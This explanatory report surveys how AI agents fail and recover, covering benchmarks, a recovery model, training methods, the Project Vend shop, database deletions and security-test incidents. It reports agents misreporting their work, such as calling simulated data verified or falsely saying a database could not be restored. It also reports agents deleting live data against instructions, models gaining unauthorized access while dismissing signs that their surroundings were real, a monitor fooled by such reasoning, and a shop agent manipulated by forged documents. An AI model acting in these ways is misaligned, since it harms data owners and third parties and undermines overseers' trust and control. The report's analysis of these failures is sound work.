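OS-RecoveryEval starts from runs that had already failed, so it leaves out every mistake that an agent repaired in time. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the original tasks and contributed only 27 failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 tasks and repairs it in 70. The benchmark would contain only the other 30, and if the agent recovered in 22% of those, it would score 22% even though it usually repairs its mistakes. The benchmark is therefore more useful for studying why hard cases stay unrepaired than for estimating how often agents recover in ordinary work.

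The selection matters even more in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, studied 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, mostly on research questions. In a typical run, the error that led to the failure occurred less than a fifth of the way through.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of them, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

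Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The lack of complete corrections is largely due to how the runs were chosen, because a group of agents that removed its error would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The more useful finding is that most of these agents, unlike KataGo, had evidence of the error available to them.

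Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report checking whether people using the same method agreed with it. For 88 of the runs, they compared the step where Claude said the error began with the step that existing human labels mark as deciding the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, though they can differ because an error can begin well before it becomes decisive. The agents also did not cause all of the failures. In 26 of the 58 runs in one of the source collections, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in nearly all of these the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had produced.

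In the same study, the annotator judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough for them to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would probably have repeated the error.

### Agents respond to error messages and miss quieter problems

Newer models do well when they get feedback that they have made a mistake. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents used models including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4. They had to find food, make tools, build shelters and explore dungeons. The game is forgiving in several ways. For example, a character that loses a fight can try again, and the enemy may still be injured from the first attempt.

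Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate it, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a better site. All but one of those that ran short of materials or lost a fight later succeeded at the same kind of task. Some needed many attempts, and the game rejected one agent's choice of building site 468 times. The game rejects such a choice before anything happens, so the rejections presumably did little harm beyond using up time. Repeating a mistake that often would do more harm if each attempt took effect, as a mistaken payment does.

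The agents did worse when no message prompted them. Five agents finished a shelter with all 37 pieces, but two never fitted a lock to the door. The lock needs only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions are on the same page as the shelter's. Lin and colleagues suggest that these agents treated the job as done once the game's counter reached 37 out of 37. Most agents also entered dungeons without a full set of equipment and got no further than the first or second floor.

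Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which researchers made agents' tools fail. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. An environment that rejects bad actions with a clear message is therefore much more forgiving for current agents than one that accepts them and allows corrections later, even if mistakes are equally easy to undo in both.

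*ASIWorld* tested the newest models of these experiments, but it consists of a single run. Most of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the strongest models in OS-RecoveryEval are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Current models probably recover more often, since the models in OS-RecoveryEval that completed more tasks from a clean start also tended to recover from more of their failures. But the survival game is too different from office work to show how large the improvement is, and agents clearly still have trouble with unannounced problems.

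### Earlier errors can cause later ones

Mistakes tend to come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent fixing software made an error on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step, but on 40.4% of steps that followed an error. For terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

At these rates, a streak of errors lasts only 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in terminal work. Agents soon return to steps that look sensible, but the damage from their earlier errors may remain. This is consistent with the many failed runs whose last step looked correct.

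The clusters don't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard part of a task can cause several errors in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of errors directly. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

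The researchers wrote the models' earlier answers for them and made a chosen share of those answers wrong. They then checked whether the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. The models were still less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models coped better with a long, error-free history, but they were still vulnerable to one with many errors.

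A model that has learned to continue text in a likely way may make more errors when its history is full of them. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each addition without using their previous answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that answered directly.

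Many agents now reason before they act, so this effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But an agent in the middle of a project can't ignore its history in the same way, because it needs to know which files it has changed and what it has promised to whom. If its notes contain a false statement, it can still reach wrong conclusions by reasoning carefully from them.

Vending-Bench, a benchmark that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, shows how this can happen in simple work. An agent runs a simulated vending business. Each decision is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to a summary by Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model had some runs that failed after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. These failures did not coincide with the model running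 out of room for its history, so lack of space alone doesn't explain them. A late delivery should cost a shop little if the owner notices and adjusts, but an agent that keeps acting on the wrong delivery date can lose far more.

### Recovery rates over 100 steps

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters so much in long tasks. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one that the agent could still repair, and failed if the damage is permanent. At each step:

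- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r.
- A contaminated run fails with probability b.

Let C and X be the chances that a run is clean and contaminated at some step. One step later, they are

C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

and any remaining probability belongs to failed runs. Suppose q is 0.03, r is 0.30 and b is 0.05, and the run starts clean. After one step it is clean with probability 97% and contaminated with probability 3%. After two steps the chances are 95.0% and 4.9%, and it has already failed with probability 0.15%.

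The table shows the results after 100 steps, with q = 0.03 throughout. The agent eventually repairs a given error with probability r / (r + b).

| Recovery rate r | Failure rate b | Errors repaired | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 62% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.022 | 0.05 | 31% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 48% | 26% | 26% |

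The agents in the first two rows make errors equally often when their runs are clean, but the one that recovers more slowly is more than twice as likely to fail. An agent has about three chances to go wrong in a run of 100 steps, so even if it is fairly likely to repair each error, the risk of failure over the whole run is substantial.

The model's recovery rates are per step, so they can't be compared directly with the 30.5% of runs in which Rahman and colleagues saw a recovery. The third row gives a rough conversion. If contaminated runs fail at a rate of 0.05 per step and recover at a rate of 0.022, they recover from about 31% of errors. Over 100 steps, almost four fifths of such runs would fail.

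The last row shows a slow-to-recover agent in a more forgiving environment, where an unrepaired error is only a fifth as likely to cause permanent damage at each step. This agent fails less often than the fast-recovering agent in the first row, but 26% of its runs end with an error still in them, compared with 5% for the other. A forgiving environment gives an agent more time to repair its errors, but someone may still have to find the ones that remain.

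An opponent could undo much of this protection by causing errors more often. If q rises from 0.03 to 0.30 in the first row, the chance of failure rises from 32% to 91%. The opponent could also cause errors that the agent is especially slow to notice, which would lower r.

All these rates are invented, and they are constant throughout a run in the model. Real recovery rates probably fall as an error spreads. In OS-RecoveryEval, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of its mistakes when it took over immediately, but only 18% when it took over 20 steps later.

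### Training agents to recover

Developers have often trained computer-use agents on examples in which everything goes well, so the agents get little practice at repairing mistakes. To provide that practice, Hu and colleagues combined short desktop tasks into longer ones, let models fail at them, and replayed the failures to various points after the mistake. A model then tried to recover with increasingly specific hints, and a stronger model took over if it never succeeded. The researchers removed the hints from the successful recoveries and used 8,577 of them as training examples.

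The training raised the unaided recovery rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 0.35% to 10.33%. It also raised the model's success rate on tasks from a clean start from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised the success rate only to 13.8% and did not change the recovery rate. Training on successful runs and training on recovery therefore seem to teach different things, at least for this model.

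When the trained model took over failures by Kimi-K3, it recovered from 14.9% of them, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3, even though Kimi-K3 completes far more tasks from a clean start. This comparison somewhat favours the trained model, since the failures were cases already difficult for Kimi-K3. The trained model recovered from no failures when the handover came 20 or more steps after the mistake. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the training with a longer-lasting memory and a way to restore earlier states of the computer.

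Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Before training, their small model, Qwen3-8B, made at least one error in 84% of runs and corrected all of its errors in only 14% of those runs. Their method searches for points where similar runs began to differ in success or where the agent got stuck in a loop. It restarts the run there with a hint and rewards the agent according to how much better the new attempt is. As in the desktop experiment, the model learns from the recovery without seeing the hint. Li and Cai report better average results than other training methods on two tool-use benchmarks.

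A separate checker is another option, since models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). General-purpose models are also poor checkers. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best found it in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human annotations, and it was better at finding mistakes than the large models.

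Rahman and colleagues used Scout to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 82% to 90% on one set of terminal tasks and from 76% to 78% on a set of software tasks. The method works only if the agent can make several attempts without consequences, for example on separate copies of a project, so it would not help an agent that gets a single chance to negotiate a contract.

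### Lasting damage on the way to a finished task

An agent can complete its task and still cause irreversible harm. Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs, including those counted as successes, for unsafe actions and used language models to judge the candidates. They found 65 such actions. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. About 75% of the actions were irreversible, which amounts to roughly one irreversible action for every 50 runs.

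Many of these actions came late in a long run, when the agent was short of space or other resources. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space while building a program and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then succeeded, and the run counted as solved. The tests that help software agents recover from their mistakes would not have caught the deletion, because they check whether the program works, not whether other files are missing.

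Between 3 and 14 of the successful runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so such a filter would offer limited protection.

Attempts at recovery can also do harm. An agent that sends a payment and gets no confirmation can't tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation did, so if it tries again, it may pay twice. In one 2026 benchmark that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Another benchmark tested a standard remedy, attaching a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can discard repeats. The keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, and they don't depend on the agent noticing its mistake.

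## Reports from deployed agents: which losses could be undone

None of the recovery experiments had an opponent, and a failed run did no harm outside the experiment. Deployed agents deal with customers who may try to trick them, and can lose money or data that people need. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from individual cases, which can show what limited a particular loss but not how common such losses are.

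### A small shop with mischievous customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, which also built the simulated shop in Vending-Bench, supplied the goods and restocked the fridge.

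The employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items, but they talked it into giving out numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Claudius also lost money without being persuaded. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

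A shop can usually survive a single bad price because the owner can raise it before the next sale, but Claudius did not reliably correct its prices. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On an item that cost $1.00 and normally sold for $1.25, the discount would cut the price to about $0.94, so the shop would lose money on almost every sale. As in the poker matches, small losses from a consistent weakness added up, and the shop lost money overall.

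### The shop becomes profitable

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering and had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

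Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so the same weakness could cause both to fail. Anthropic credits the fixed procedures more than the manager, and thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

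People also stopped some bad deals. An employee asked for a contract that would fix the price of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. The shop's small size kept the money at stake low in both cases, but it doesn't limit legal liability in the same way.

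It is hard to tell how much less exploitable Claudius had become. Anthropic reports that it handled honest customers much better but remained an easy target for employees who set out to trick it. Those employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so some of the improvement came from fewer attempts to exploit it.

### New opponents empty the shop again

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop for three weeks, according to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the first version. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, to give goods away for a day. Another accused it of breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and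 was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The newspaper later returned the console.

The second version, with the newer model and the AI manager, refused such requests for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its record of the conversation filled up. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

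A setup that made money in one office failed within weeks in another, where the customers were new and determined. KataGo's record worsened in a similar way once it faced a trained attacker. Customers exploited the shop until it had given away nearly all its stock, so relative to the size of the business, the loss was about as complete as a lost game of Go. It was still only about $1,000, because the shop had little to lose and people could end the experiment at any time. Larger stakes would increase the loss and also give people a stronger reason to attack.

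Later agents from Andon Labs seem harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes one that bought supplies for a conference while about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break it. It rejected a forged letter that used a hotel's letterhead and named senior staff. But it lost track of several ordinary orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference, so the goods barely arrived in time. In this test a heavy workload caused more trouble than deception, though the journalists had less time to find a weakness than the attackers of KataGo did.

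Andon Labs also opened a full-sized store in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, run by an agent called Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the store lost $13,000 in about its first two weeks, more than ten times what the newsroom shop lost, although its customers weren't trying to bankrupt it. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them for sale, and its muddled work schedule closed the store for three days. New shops often lose money at first, so the loss is weak evidence of Luna's skill, but it does show that scale can matter more than opposition. The company's founders had themselves signed the largest commitment, a three-year lease worth $270,000 in rent.

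### Four deleted databases

A coding agent can delete years of records with one command, while a shopkeeper's losses build up one sale at a time. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the owners got back most or all of their data, though not always from the backups they were relying on.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What survived | Who recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Earlier versions | The user |
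| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | A course platform and its visible backups | A hidden copy | Amazon's support staff |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its recent backups | Data held by the hosting company | The hosting company |
| Personal website, July 2026 | All 22 tables of a database | Backups and other sources | The developer |

In the first case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. Vanlightly recounts that the agent deleted Lemkin's live database although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then said that the database could not be restored to an earlier version. According to posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin found that restoring it did work. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating test databases from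 live ones, improved its restore function and added a planning-only mode.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware, he had decided to let the two sites share one setup to save money, against Claude's advice. A configuration mistake on a new laptop then made the live system look like a set of duplicates. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how the agent ran a command that removed the live system. Two and a half years of records disappeared, along with the backups Grigorev could see.

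AWS support staff found another copy that did not appear on Grigorev's screen. BestHub reports that the platform was running again within a day, with 1.9 million rows in the table of course answers. Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan to get this help, which raised his cloud bill by about 10%. Before the upgrade, he could not have known that the data still existed.

### PocketOS and the missing undo button

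PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on the company's test system when a login failed. Crane, the founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a password-like token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

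Several safeguards failed together. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but it ran one. The hosting company, Railway, kept its regular backups in the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately.

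The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

By Monday Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company also keeps copies at other sites in case of disasters such as a fire. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from software and to the deletion of backups. Even a complete recovery, however, couldn't undo Saturday's disruption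 to the rental companies.

### A personal website loses 22 tables

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database and permission to run commands by itself. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent used a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database, which it empties before it starts. The agent gave it the address of the live database, which the tool then emptied.

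Within minutes the agent noticed something was wrong, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This was more useful than the Replit agent's false statement that nothing could be restored, because an owner who learns of a loss at once can look for copies before they expire. Backups held only part of the data, but the developer recovered most of the rest from other sources and rebuilt the site. The project was personal, so the interruption did little harm to anyone else.

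### Mistaking the real world for a test

In at least three of the four deletions, the agent wrongly assumed that what it was deleting was disposable. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Claude Code mistook Grigorev's live platform for duplicates, and Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as scratch space.

Mistaking a live system for a test system is especially dangerous because the agent misjudges how forgiving its environment is. It has good reason to act boldly in a test system, where nothing it breaks matters, but here it takes its greatest risks where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resetting a test database saves five minutes of careful cleaning. An agent that does this 1,000 times saves about 83 hours. If one of those databases is live and takes 100 hours to rebuild, the agent has lost more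 time than it saved.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the same kind of misjudgement in a more serious setting. It examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed the instructions. After closer study, it concluded that they had tended to dismiss or misread considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

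The models responded differently to evidence that their surroundings were real. One recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Another eventually realized that it was not in a simulation and stopped, though it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. A third, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers gave it clearer signs that they were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This differs from KataGo's blind spot, because better information about the situation often did not change the model's actions.

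A second safeguard could have failed for the same reason. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and the monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Nobody was trying to exploit the models in these incidents. The people most affected had no part in the tests and couldn't supervise the models, and no backup they kept could have undone the access. An operator may therefore consider a test forgiving because its own losses are small, even though other people suffer the damage that can't be undone.

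### What case reports leave out

Press coverage can make agents' mistakes look harder to undo than they usually are. Tom's Hardware covered an agent that deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, but a file deleted and restored a minute later does not make the news. Suppose agents make 10,000 such mistakes and someone repairs all but four. If the press reports those four and six dramatic recoveries, 40% of the reported losses are permanent, compared with 0.04% of all losses. Permanent losses can also be underreported, because companies may keep embarrassing ones quiet and unnoticed errors go unreported.

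A report published soon after an incident may describe data as lost that is later recovered. Crane published his account before Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. A researcher who counted permanent losses from such entries would probably count too many.

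It is sometimes unclear whether an agent caused the loss. In October 2026 news outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series weeks before its planned premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* traces the claim to unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treats it as disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, denied the claim (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). Months of work were lost and the premiere has moved to 2027, but the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again.

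Incident databases have the same problems because they draw on press reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on the newsroom shop is based on a single article. It dates the incident to the article's publication, about a month after the shop opened, because nobody recorded exactly when the losses began.

A better method is to search all of an agent's runs for harm. Anthropic found the first three security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result can't be read as an error rate, because most of the runs probably had no chance to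 affect outside systems and the search looked for one serious kind of harm, not for everyday mistakes.

The audit by Rahman and colleagues found about one irreversible unsafe action per 50 runs, which suggests that smaller permanent losses are much more common than news reports imply. But it covered agents on benchmark tasks, where nobody's real data was at risk. Public figures from everyday use are scarce. Anthropic's counts of how often people interrupt Claude Code measure how closely people watch it, but not how often they later have to reverse its actions. To estimate how forgiving ordinary work is, a developer would need to record how many actions people reverse, how long each error goes unnoticed, and how much damage remains after the repair.

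### Protection that depends on someone noticing

In these cases, the environment limited some of the losses without anyone having to react quickly. The newsroom shop could give away only what it had. The Swedish editors still had their raw footage, and Crane's customers could rebuild bookings from a payment company's own records. Andon Labs directly employs the workers in its San Francisco store and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by Luna can't cost them their wages.

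Other protection came from people who happened to be paying attention, such as the employee who knew the law on onion contracts. Recovery often depended on such people too. Crane reached Railway's chief executive in public within ten minutes, Lemkin's posts drew a response from Replit's chief executive, and Grigorev paid for faster support. An owner with a smaller audience or budget might have waited longer or given up. If a flaw in a popular model caused hundreds of deletions on the same day, many owners would have to wait for support staff.

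This second kind of protection weakens as people supervise less. Fortune (2026) reports that Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. He now approves each plan himself. Andon Labs has instead reduced supervision, moving from a shop where people approved every purchase to stores and cafés that it describes as having no human decision-makers.

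Harm can grow faster than the number of agents when the number of supervisors stays the same. Suppose one person can check 200 actions a day, and each agent takes 400. One agent leaves 200 actions a day unchecked, while ten agents leave 3,800, or 19 times as many. If one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and the person catches every harmful action they check, one goes uncaught about every 50 days with one agent and every two or three days with ten.

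Developers can replace some of this attention with limits that always apply. Replit's separation of test and live databases works even if nobody is watching, provided the agent can't get around it. Railway's 48-hour delay helps only if someone discovers the deletion in time. The agent deleted PocketOS's data on a Friday afternoon, and Crane noticed almost immediately. If an unsupervised agent did the same today and nobody checked until Monday morning, the delay would have expired.
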